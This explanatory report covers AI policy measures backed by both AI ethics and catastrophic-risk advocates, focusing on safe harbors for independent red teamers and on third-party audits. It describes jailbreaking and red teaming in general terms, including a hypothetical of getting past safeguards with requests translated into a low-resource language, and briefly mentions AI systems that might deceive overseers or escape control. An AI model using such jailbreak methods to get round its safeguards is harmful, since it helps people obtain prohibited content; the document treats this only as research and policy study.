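# Policy measures backed by both AI ethics and catastrophic-risk advocates

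## Who are the two camps, and why would they back the same measures?

Two groups of researchers and campaigners press governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). One is concerned mainly with harm that AI systems already do to people, the other mainly with catastrophes that more advanced systems might cause. They have attacked each other in public for years over which of these dangers deserves the money and the attention. Yet much of what they ask governments to do is the same. Six measures recur on both sides:

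- Protection of independent researchers, often through a "researcher safe harbor": a promise or a law that people who test an AI system in good faith will not face a lawsuit or lose their accounts.
- Third-party audits: examinations of an AI system or its developer by someone who is neither the developer nor its customer.
- Mandatory transparency: a legal duty on developers to disclose such things as training data, test results and safety plans.
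- Incident reporting: a duty to tell a public body when an AI system has done harm or come close to it.
- Whistleblower protection: rules against punishing AI workers who disclose dangers or wrongdoing at their companies.
- Developer liability: a duty on the company that built a system to pay for the damage it does.

Some laws of this kind cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Statutes often define these models by the computing power used to train them. A small program that sorts job applications falls outside such a law, no matter how much it discriminates.

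### What each camp works on

The AI ethics camp is made up of researchers and groups concerned mainly with harm that AI systems already do to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. It grew out of studies of systems in use, including face-analysis software that made more errors on some groups than others and a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018. Typical organisations are the AI Now Institute in New York, AlgorithmWatch in Berlin and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded.

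The catastrophic-risk camp, whose members are also called AI safety advocates, consists of researchers and groups mainly concerned with mass harm or loss of control from advanced AI. They ask whether a highly capable system could help someone build a weapon, deceive the people overseeing it or escape human control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), who assembled 3,555 research papers from the two fields for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, noted that the camp has no peer-reviewed conference devoted to its subject. Much of its newest work appears as preprints and blog posts. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are typical organisations.

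According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to blame an institution that has passed old inequities into the data. Ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction diverts talent and funding from people who are suffering now. Safety researchers object that demands such as "justice" are too vague for engineers to implement.

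Many people fit both descriptions. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called the two-camp picture a simplification on the podcast episode *Helen Toner and Zach Arnold on a Common Agenda* (Frazier, Toner and colleagues, 2024), and the host suggested that a person might be 30 per cent in one camp and 70 per cent in the other. Roytburg and Miller's figures partly support this. Among authors with at least two papers in their sample, 51 per cent had used the vocabulary of both fields. But the measure is generous, since one stray keyword was enough to move an author into the mixed group, and about 83 per cent of co-authorships were within a single category.

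Many supporters of these measures belong to neither camp. Consumer organisations, children's advocates, trade unions and groups that help whistleblowers were working on other causes before they took up AI, and they would want some of these measures even if nobody had written about superintelligence or algorithmic fairness. A union's support for a bill is therefore poor evidence of what either camp thinks of it.

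### The letters of 2023

The quarrel peaked in late March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace them. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The research it cited included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

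In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues rejected the letter, accusing it of "fearmongering and AI hype" and tracing its worries to longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to the far future. They objected that it addressed none of the harms already under way: exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also made a fair point that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible, when responsibility belongs to the company that built it. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

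The other side could be just as dismissive. Asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that after extinction all these other issues "cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), co-written by Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, quotes the remark as evidence that the safety field decides whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. By the paper's count, safety research rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking ethics research.

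Despite the insults, the documents from that spring have a good deal in common. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a follow-up to the pause letter published two weeks after the reply, turned the letter's closing list of reforms into recommendations for governments.

| Demand | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Policy paper, Future of Life Institute | Reply, Gebru and colleagues |
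|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on synthetic media | Provenance and watermarking systems | Provenance standards; chatbots must identify themselves | Agrees with the letter; people should always know when media are synthetic |
| Responsibility for harm | Liability for harm that AI causes | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
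| Disclosure | No specific demand | Developers disclose the risks that remain after mitigation | Developers disclose training data and model architectures |
| Audits | An auditing and certification "ecosystem" | Mandatory third-party audit and certification before deployment | No demand |
| Incident records | No demand | National agencies make record-keeping compulsory | No demand |
| Labour | No demand on working conditions | No demand on working conditions | An end to exploitative labour practices |

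The two sides agree most clearly on labeling synthetic media, and the reply acknowledges this outright. Both also want developers held responsible for harm, but the policy paper is far more definite. It calls for strict liability, which means a developer pays without anyone having to prove carelessness, while the reply's word "accountable" could mean that or something much weaker. Both sides wanted developers to disclose their records, but they were looking for different information.

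The policy paper uses standard examples from the ethics camp to argue for the measures in the audit and incident rows, so those rows are less one-sided than they look. Its example of a system that needs an audit is a credit-scoring program that discriminates against ethnic groups, and its example of a safety incident is the arrest of an innocent person after a facial recognition error. An organisation looking for allies has good reason to choose such examples, so they are weak evidence of what the institute would fight for, but they do show that it saw no difficulty in covering those harms with its own proposals.

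The European Union was already drafting its AI Act, which offered a better test. The question was whether the Act should cover general-purpose systems, which can serve many tasks, or only the particular uses customers make of them. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) had supported including general-purpose systems and cited the argument that an exemption would put the whole burden of compliance on users rather than developers. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute released a brief against the same exemption. According to Open Future's summary, *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), the institute argued that the companies that develop these models must answer for the data they use and the design choices they make. Gebru, who had helped write the reply to the pause letter about two weeks earlier, was one of the experts who led the brief. AlgorithmWatch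 dismissed talk of doom as a red herring and, in the same statement, demanded that the Act cover general-purpose AI.

### Arnold and Toner's list

Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, both of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the fullest early attempt to write down the common ground. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024), they named six policies that they thought "doomers" and "ethicists" could each support for their own reasons.

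They first called for expertise inside government, because an agency without skilled staff cannot regulate any kind of AI risk. They then called for better measurement science, because tests of AI systems were crude and hard to reproduce, and marketing departments could pick the most favorable scores. They also wanted third-party audits. As a start, federal agencies could require certification for some of the AI they buy, and Congress could create a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of public companies. They wanted a public system for tracking incidents, with government funding and the power to investigate. Developers of high-stakes systems, including frontier models, would have to disclose such things as training data, internal test results and risk management practices. Finally, they wanted the law to specify who is liable when AI causes harm.

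Most of these measures serve both camps because they narrow the gap between what developers and regulators know. A developer knows what went into a model, what its own tests found and which complaints came in afterwards, while a regulator knows roughly what the company has chosen to reveal. Someone who suspects that a lending model turns down Black applicants needs those records, as does someone who suspects that a chatbot can coach users through making a nerve agent. An auditor with a right of access helps both, as does a law that requires the records to be made public.

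Where the law is unclear about who pays for the harm an AI system causes, the victims usually do, and a developer that spends heavily on safety gains little over a rival that does not. Making developers liable gives them a financial reason to be careful, whether the harm is a wrongful arrest or a failed power grid.

The two camps also had a tactical reason to combine. Arnold and Toner pointed to a manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies. Technology companies were lobbying hard by then, and Toner recalled that legislators who consulted five experts could get five different answers.

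Arnold and Toner drew up the list from their own research and from conversations with advocates. They did not poll either camp, so it is best read as a well-informed proposal. In the podcast, Toner called the items basic "building blocks" and conceded that they had not emerged as top priorities, because a person who starts from one particular harm does not think of them first. This matters a great deal for any coalition, since campaigners who want limits on facial recognition and campaigners who want nobody to build superintelligence might each only be settling for audits and incident databases.

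The list omits two of the six recurring measures, whistleblower protection and the researcher safe harbor, though an open letter had asked for the safe harbor earlier in 2024. Both appear in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025. Some of its signatories had written a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a decade, while the others had argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Together they backed transparency, independent audits, reporting, stronger whistleblower protection and safe harbors for researchers, but they did not mention liability. The sceptics in the group doubt the speed of AI progress, but that does not put them in the ethics camp. The statement therefore shows that people can support these measures together despite deep disagreement about forecasts, but it is harder to say whether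 they would if they disagreed about whose suffering comes first.

### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The law professor Cass Sunstein called this sort of bargain an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people settle on a result, and perhaps on a modest reason for it, while leaving their deeper principles out of the discussion. His lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), give the example of a law protecting endangered species. One supporter believes that humans owe something to nature itself, another cares about stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. All of them can vote for the same statute without first agreeing on why.

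AI policy seems well suited to the method. Nobody will soon settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, or how to weigh it against discrimination today. Legislatures will act before then, and they can pass an audit requirement without resolving either question.

The agreement between the two camps is weakest on details. Sunstein observed that legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "reasonable", which people who were never party to the agreement then had to define. An AI law that requires developers to assess "serious risks" would likewise leave someone else to list those risks, and where companies have written their own lists, the lists have been lopsided. Silva and Oduro point out that the safety frameworks of frontier developers converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most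 have no threshold at which racial discrimination would oblige the company to act. They name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

Such agreements can also collapse without warning. Because the parties never compared their reasons, they may not know which amendment would make one of them withdraw its support. An exemption for smaller models matters fairly little to the catastrophic-risk camp, but it could remove nearly everything the ethics camp wanted from the bill, since the systems that screen tenants or job applicants are seldom frontier models.

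So the bare statement that both camps support a measure can mean very different things, and it helps to separate three levels of agreement.

Agreement in name exists when both camps endorse a measure under the same label. Both say that they want third-party audits, for instance.

The two camps agree on a measure's design when they want the same scope, powers and enforcement. For audits, that would mean agreeing on whether the auditor checks AI systems for bias as well as for whether they help users with weapons, which documents the auditor can demand, and what happens to a company that fails.

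The two camps agree in priority when each puts effort into a measure even if the version on offer mainly serves the other. This is the most demanding level of agreement, and Toner's remark about building blocks gives a reason to expect less of it. Signing a joint letter takes almost no effort and can establish agreement in name. Finding agreement in design requires reading the bills. Agreement in priority shows only in what people do, such as whether they testify or lobby for a law that would do little about the harm they fear most.

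## Should independent researchers be protected when they test AI models?

People who look for flaws in an AI model have to do things that ordinary users agree not to do. To find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, or whether it gives women worse career advice, they have to ask for the bad output, usually many times and often with disguised requests. Researchers call a request that gets past a model's safeguards a jailbreak, and a deliberate search for harmful behaviour red teaming. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that in early 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of this work, with few exceptions for people acting in good faith.

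A researcher safe harbor would make an exception for outsiders who test a released product on their own initiative, not for auditors whom a company hires or a law requires. It is unrelated to liability shields, which protect companies but are often called safe harbors in bills too.

### How a closed account stops research

The most widely used models run on their developers' computers, and nobody can use them without opening an account and accepting the developer's terms. A researcher who then sends a few hundred jailbreaks has broken a contract, and the developer can close the account, in many cases without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. This can also disrupt the researcher's other work, which often relies on the same account. Social media companies had already used their terms to keep academics and journalists out, but their critics could still read public posts, whereas a chatbot's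 replies are visible only to the user and the company.

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but one case was already public. Reid Southen, an artist and a co-author of the paper, had found a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. The company banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. Its terms came to include a warning to users whose infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

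Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who enters its computers without authorization or goes beyond the access it granted, which a jailbreak might do. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Some violations of either law are crimes. Security researchers had faced claims under the computer-fraud law before, but Longpre and colleagues named no AI developer that had sued a good-faith tester. Their closest example was OpenAI's allegation, in its defense against a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT.

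It is hard to say how much research all this prevents. In informal discussions, the authors and their colleagues described waiting for somebody else to go first, testing text when images would have been more revealing, and sharing results with a few friends instead of publishing them. But the authors admitted that these people had all gone ahead with such work, so the discussions missed anyone frightened off altogether. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives a firmer example. The team behind Masterkey, a study of jailbreaks, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The team reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. So the danger is real but varies by company, and researchers cannot tell beforehand which one will object.

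### The letter of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 the authors published their paper together with an open letter that asked AI companies for two promises.

The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue researchers. The company waives the terms of service that would prohibit the research, treats the work as "authorized" under the computer-fraud law, and gives up any claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that the researcher bypassed its safeguards. If someone else sues, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

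The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company must make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers, review requests for research access independently and promptly, hear appeals openly and restore accounts that it should not have closed. It may not limit research merely because the results could hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits take over some of the vetting, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers. A company that chooses its own critics has an incentive to choose lenient ones, and applicants to OpenAI's programme had a strong impression that knowing someone there helped.

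In return, researchers accept what security specialists call responsible disclosure. They test only the systems the company has declared in scope, leave other people's data alone, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. A court or an independent reviewer later decides whether the research was in good faith, based on what the researcher did. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, and the authors considered ending this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

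Both promises cover any flaw that makes a model produce content the company's own usage policy prohibits. Usage policies prohibit hate speech and abusive images as well as help with weapons, so people can support the proposal without saying which of these is worse. The proposal uses the term "safety research" for all of this work, including the study of bias.

But no company can promise immunity from prosecution. In some places, asking an image generator for certain kinds of pictures is a crime whatever the purpose. The authors therefore recommended that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors.

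More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They included Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow from the AI ethics camp known for auditing face-analysis software, and Adam Gleave, from the catastrophic-risk camp, a founder of the research group FAR.AI. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a non-profit that helps communities find harmful flaws in AI systems, also endorsed it. In its statement, *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues hoped that voluntary policies would lead to deeper change, since a company that receives reports of harm can learn how to act on them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, later joined the statement in Asterisk that also backed safe harbors.

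The paper compares seven developers as they stood in early 2024:

| Developer | Protection for research on how models behave | Gives reasons when it enforces its policy | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial: covers "academic model safety research", with unclear limits | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Partial: allows stress tests if testers report the results, but makes no legal promise | No | No |
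| Anthropic | None beyond security research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | None beyond security and privacy research, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Google | None | Some | No |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

The leading companies pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but the table shows poor follow-through. It also shows that a formal right can offer little protection. Midjourney had an appeals process, yet Longpre and colleagues knew of more suspensions there than at any other company.

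OpenAI had widened its policy in late January, after reading a draft of the paper, but the policy's wording is narrower than the paper's. Southen is not an academic, and a test for copied images may not count as safety research, so the policy might not have helped in the one case that was public.

### One flaw, with and without protection

Suppose a doctoral student suspects that a chatbot's safeguards work in English but fail in Zulu. The suspicion is plausible, since researchers reported in 2023 that they could jailbreak GPT-4 by using languages with little training data.

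Without protection, she opens an account and agrees not to bypass the safeguards. She translates a few hundred prohibited requests, and the chatbot answers many of them. Halfway through, an automated filter flags her and the company suspends her account without explanation, which also stops her other experiments. She could open a second account with another credit card, but that would break the terms again. Reporting the flaw would mean admitting how she found it, and she doesn't know whether anyone at the company would reply. She mentions it to two colleagues and moves on to a safer topic, leaving the flaw unfixed for anyone who might find and misuse it.

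With protection, she registers before she starts. In the most detailed version of the scheme, she gives her name, her university, the key that identifies her account, the sensitive topics she will raise and a timetable. When the filter flags her, the company looks up her registration and checks whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether her requests fit the plan and whether she has followed the disclosure rules. If it still has doubts, it can suspend her, but it has to explain the suspension to her supervisor or department. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. She reports the flaw through the same system, waits the 90 days and publishes.

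This scheme ensures that the company hears about the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to act, although the company isn't required to fix the flaw.

### Could criminals pose as researchers?

A criminal could fill in the same form, but Longpre and colleagues replied that the protection depends on people's conduct rather than on what they call themselves. Someone who breaks the law or ignores the disclosure rules has no safe harbor, and the company can sue as before. Borrowing from an earlier proposal for social media research, they argued that a safe harbor built this way would enable no more misuse than already happens without one.

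The reply is convincing when it comes to lawsuits. A lawsuit comes after the event, so nothing is lost if a court decides then whether the defendant deserved protection. The fear of a contract claim also deters few people who are planning a serious crime.

The reply is much weaker for account suspensions. A company suspends an account to stop ongoing misuse, and if it waits to see whether the user files a report, the user may already have the instructions. The paper accepted that companies might have to review some exemptions in advance, and argued that registration, with the institution vouching for the work, would probably exclude the vast majority of malicious users. It would not exclude a real student with bad intentions or someone who had stolen a researcher's key. But the safe harbor only stops the company from punishing the account and leaves the model's safeguards on, so an impostor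 gains extra attempts against the same defences. Those attempts matter more as models become more capable, which strengthens the case for checking people first. The paper acknowledged that the trade-off needed more empirical study.

Judging good faith afterwards means that honest researchers, like criminals, cannot be sure of protection in advance. They learn whether their conduct was acceptable only after somebody challenges it. Registration eases this worry by putting the researcher's purpose on record.

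### Where the camps may part

Registration suits catastrophic-risk advocates better than ethics advocates. Testers are asked whether they belong to a recognized academic or research institution, and the paper lists Southen without any affiliation. A tenants' group that wanted to test a chatbot's housing advice would have the same problem. Ethics researchers have long argued that people harmed by AI should help examine it, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, has called for audits that involve them. Someone who worries about engineered viruses, however, has good reason to want fewer and better-known people trying to get a model to explain how to make one.

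A company could most easily divide the coalition over copyright testing. Developers have a direct financial reason to discourage it, because every finding is potential evidence against them. Meta's licence for Llama 2 even ended access for users who brought the model's outputs into intellectual property litigation. If a developer offered to protect everything except copyright research, the catastrophic-risk camp would lose almost nothing by accepting. Bias research is a less extreme case, but a promise limited to "safety" or "security" could also exclude it without saying so.

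The two camps also have different reasons to publish. For a researcher who finds that a model discriminates, publicity is a major purpose, and 90 days of silence mainly helps the company. For a jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, the catastrophic-risk camp might want a much longer delay, or no publication of the method at all. The 90-day custom comes from ordinary software, where the developer can usually write a patch. Retraining a model may not fix the flaw, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. Longpre and colleagues noted that disclosure policies can set special criteria for the most dangerous exploits, but they did not draft any. Somebody would have to decide which findings meet such criteria, and a company would be tempted to include embarrassing ones.

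### The copyright petition

A parallel effort sought a legal exemption from the US government rather than promises from companies. In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office, which considers such exemptions every three years, to exempt research on bias in generative AI from section 1201. Three supporters, the bug-bounty company HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs.

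The Council's draft protected "AI alignment research", a phrase from the catastrophic-risk camp, even though the draft's examples included racial discrimination. A group of academics, several of whom had co-written the safe harbor paper, proposed "trustworthiness" instead because they thought it was a broader and more common term, and the Council agreed. The camps' different terms didn't prevent agreement here because both described much the same experiments.

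Opposition to the exemption came from an app-industry association, a coalition of copyright owners and the bodies that administer copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, none of which had much to do with either camp. The copy-protection bodies feared that the exemption would cover any player or television with AI in it. On the other side, the computer-crime section of the Department of Justice and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research.

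In October 2024 the Copyright Office refused the petitioners' request. The Register of Copyrights called the research socially important but concluded that section 1201 probably did not apply to it. The Register reasoned that a researcher who opens a new account after a ban still enters with valid credentials, and one who slows down to stay under a request limit is obeying that limit. A jailbreak is an unusual prompt, but the system processes it like any other, and a safeguard that lets through a nearly infinite variety of prompts hardly controls access. The obstacle for researchers was instead the companies' terms and their control of their own servers. The petitioners had cited the safe harbor paper to show that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, and the Register used that point against their request.

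The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed in part. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions could count as circumvention. It also suggested treating biased output as a kind of "security flaw", so that the existing exemption for security research would cover some of this work. The Register declined, but an Office lawyer, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

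Harley Geiger, who had argued the Council's case, and Tanvi Chopra called this a partial victory in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. A researcher who receives a section 1201 threat over a jailbreak can now cite the Office's reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't create an exemption, and the computer-fraud law is unchanged. Researchers are least protected when they test for discrimination, toxic output or fake intimate images, because existing protections are written in terms of "security". A study of whether a model can help break into a network fits that term fairly easily, so current law protects the catastrophic-risk camp's work somewhat better than the ethics camp's.

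The next round has begun. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, petitions were due in August 2026, supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 2027. AI researchers who try this route again must show that section 1201 hinders their ordinary methods, although the Office has already told them that it probably does not.

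Congress is the more promising source of protection, as the Register hinted. A statute could override terms that prohibit good-faith testing and protect researchers from prosecution, and it would bind even companies that make no voluntary promises. The Justice Department could offer more modest protection. It announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law, and Geiger and Chopra reported that it was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws.

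### Coordinated flaw disclosure

A safe harbor protects the person who finds a flaw but does little to get the report to everyone who needs it. In March 2025, a larger group of 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy took up that problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). They called for developers to offer legal safe harbors and run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, modelled on the bug bounties that reward people for finding security holes. They also called for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

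Sharing helps because many jailbreaks work on several companies' models, as Longpre and his colleagues stressed. With a common channel, the student with the Zulu prompts could reach all the developers with one report, instead of guessing which other chatbots had the same weakness and contacting each developer in turn. Unlike an incident report, a flaw report describes what a system could do, ideally before it has harmed anyone. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) urged developers to invest in what outside researchers need.

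The author list is better evidence of cooperation than the 2024 signatures, because writing a paper takes more effort than signing a letter. It includes Geiger, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who works on the dangers of frontier models, and Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence and once led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics. FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, published a talk by Longpre (2025) on the proposal, also called *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, in which he added financial rewards to the list of what researchers need. HackerOne's staff helped to write the paper, but the company's support is weaker evidence of either camp's views because it earns its money from disclosure programmes.

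Coordination makes the dispute about dangerous findings more pressing. Sending a working jailbreak to a dozen developers helps them all defend against it, but the method could then leak from any of them. A leaked finding about biased hiring advice would do little harm and might even help.

### How deep the agreement runs

The two camps' stated agreement on this measure is probably as strong as on any other. People from both camps signed the 2024 letter, and people from both wrote the 2025 proposal.

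The two camps strongly agree on the main structure of the design. The same text protects a test for racism and a test for weapons advice, and the company no longer decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Agreement is easier here than on most regulation because neither camp gives anything up when the other's researchers gain protection. The camps have not fully agreed on who qualifies as a researcher or how long a dangerous finding should stay secret, and those details would decide whether Southen or the tenants' group had any protection.

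There is little evidence that both camps treat this protection as a priority. The copyright petition was a fair test, since it began as a request about bias and grew to cover far more. Weiss, security-industry groups and a team of academics filed comments in its favour, and the academics put real work into it. The measure would have served both camps, but the groups that lobby for them, such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch, did not file comments supporting it.

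## Do both camps mean the same thing by a third-party audit?

A researcher safe harbor would let people test a model uninvited, but they would see only what any customer sees. An auditor can see much more, because the audited organisation opens its records, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Arnold and Toner list third-party audits as common ground, and both camps regularly ask for them, but the audits they describe differ in almost every practical respect.

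The ethics camp usually means a bias audit, in which the auditor checks whether a system already in use, such as a program that ranks job applicants, treats some groups worse than others. The catastrophic-risk camp usually means a safety audit of a company that builds frontier models. The auditor examines the company's models, tests and safeguards, and judges whether they support its safety claims.

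| | Bias audit of a deployed system | Safety audit of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Decisions that the system made or influenced | Models, including unreleased ones, and the company's tests, monitoring and reasoning |
| The question | Do some groups fare worse than others? | Does the evidence support the claim that the risk is low? |
| Access | Records of outcomes, with the race and sex of the people affected | Internal models, training records, confidential documents and staff |
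| Who reads the result | Job applicants, regulators, lawyers for people who were turned down | The company first, then the public, often with passages missing |
| What follows from failure | Publication; other discrimination laws may apply | Whatever the company decides, unless a law provides otherwise |

### Computing an impact ratio

The best-known bias audits are those required by New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers software that scores, ranks or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor audit it for bias every year and must post the results on its website. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require bias audits of commercial systems.

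Suppose an employer uses a program to choose which applicants get an interview. The program passes 30 of the 100 women who apply and 50 of the 100 men, so the selection rates are 30 per cent and 50 per cent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio for women = 30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide which ratios deserve a closer look. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating. The program's ratio of 0.6 is well below that, and it would have to pass 40 of the women to reach 0.8.

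The New York law also requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, because ratios for race or sex alone can hide a disparity. For example, if 100 people from each of four groups apply, the program might pass 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is then 40 per cent for women and 50 per cent for men, a ratio of exactly 0.8. The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants is also 0.8. But Black women are selected at a rate of 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for each of the other groups, a ratio of 0.6 that appears only when race and sex are combined.

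Anyone with the outcome data can repeat this calculation without looking inside the program, so the audit is cheap and easy to check. But this also limits what the auditor learns. The ratio doesn't show why the gap exists. If the program picked three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio would be the same 0.6, and chance could easily explain it. The ratio also doesn't show whether the program measures anything relevant to the job, since a program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.

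### Tracing a safety claim to its source

Safety audits have no standard calculation. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its model Claude Opus 4.6. One section dealt with the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research, and Anthropic concluded that the resulting risk of catastrophe was very low. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent March and April checking the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lets readers trace the claim to its evidence.

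The conclusion depended on the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in important fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for all of these fields. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally with evidence from other sciences.

Opus 4.6 scored near the top of the scale on Anthropic's usual tests of autonomy, so those tests could no longer settle whether it could automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

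Five of the 16 respondents at first chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted them and later wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR thought that following up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

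The lowest option on the form, "unlikely", covered any probability below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. The survey established only that fifteen employees thought the chance was less than even and that a sixteenth did not say.

METR also found a gap higher up in the argument. Even without full automation, a model could speed up AI progress enormously if it did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction.

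METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any risky field. It objected that Anthropic's evidence could not support the conclusion on its own. METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1 per cent. It also prepared a second version of the review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer, but advised readers to use the first, which dealt with the report as originally written (METR, 2026).

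The same issue came up again in the autumn, when METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but this time it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the confidential version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known the margin was so thin, and the main reason to have an auditor is to find out such things.

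Others can show that a bias auditor got the arithmetic wrong, but two competent safety auditors could read the same survey and honestly disagree about how much it proves. Safety auditors' independence and expertise therefore matter more, and it is harder for others to judge their work.

### What happened in New York

Five months after the New York law took effect, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices telling applicants about the software from 13 (about 3 per cent).

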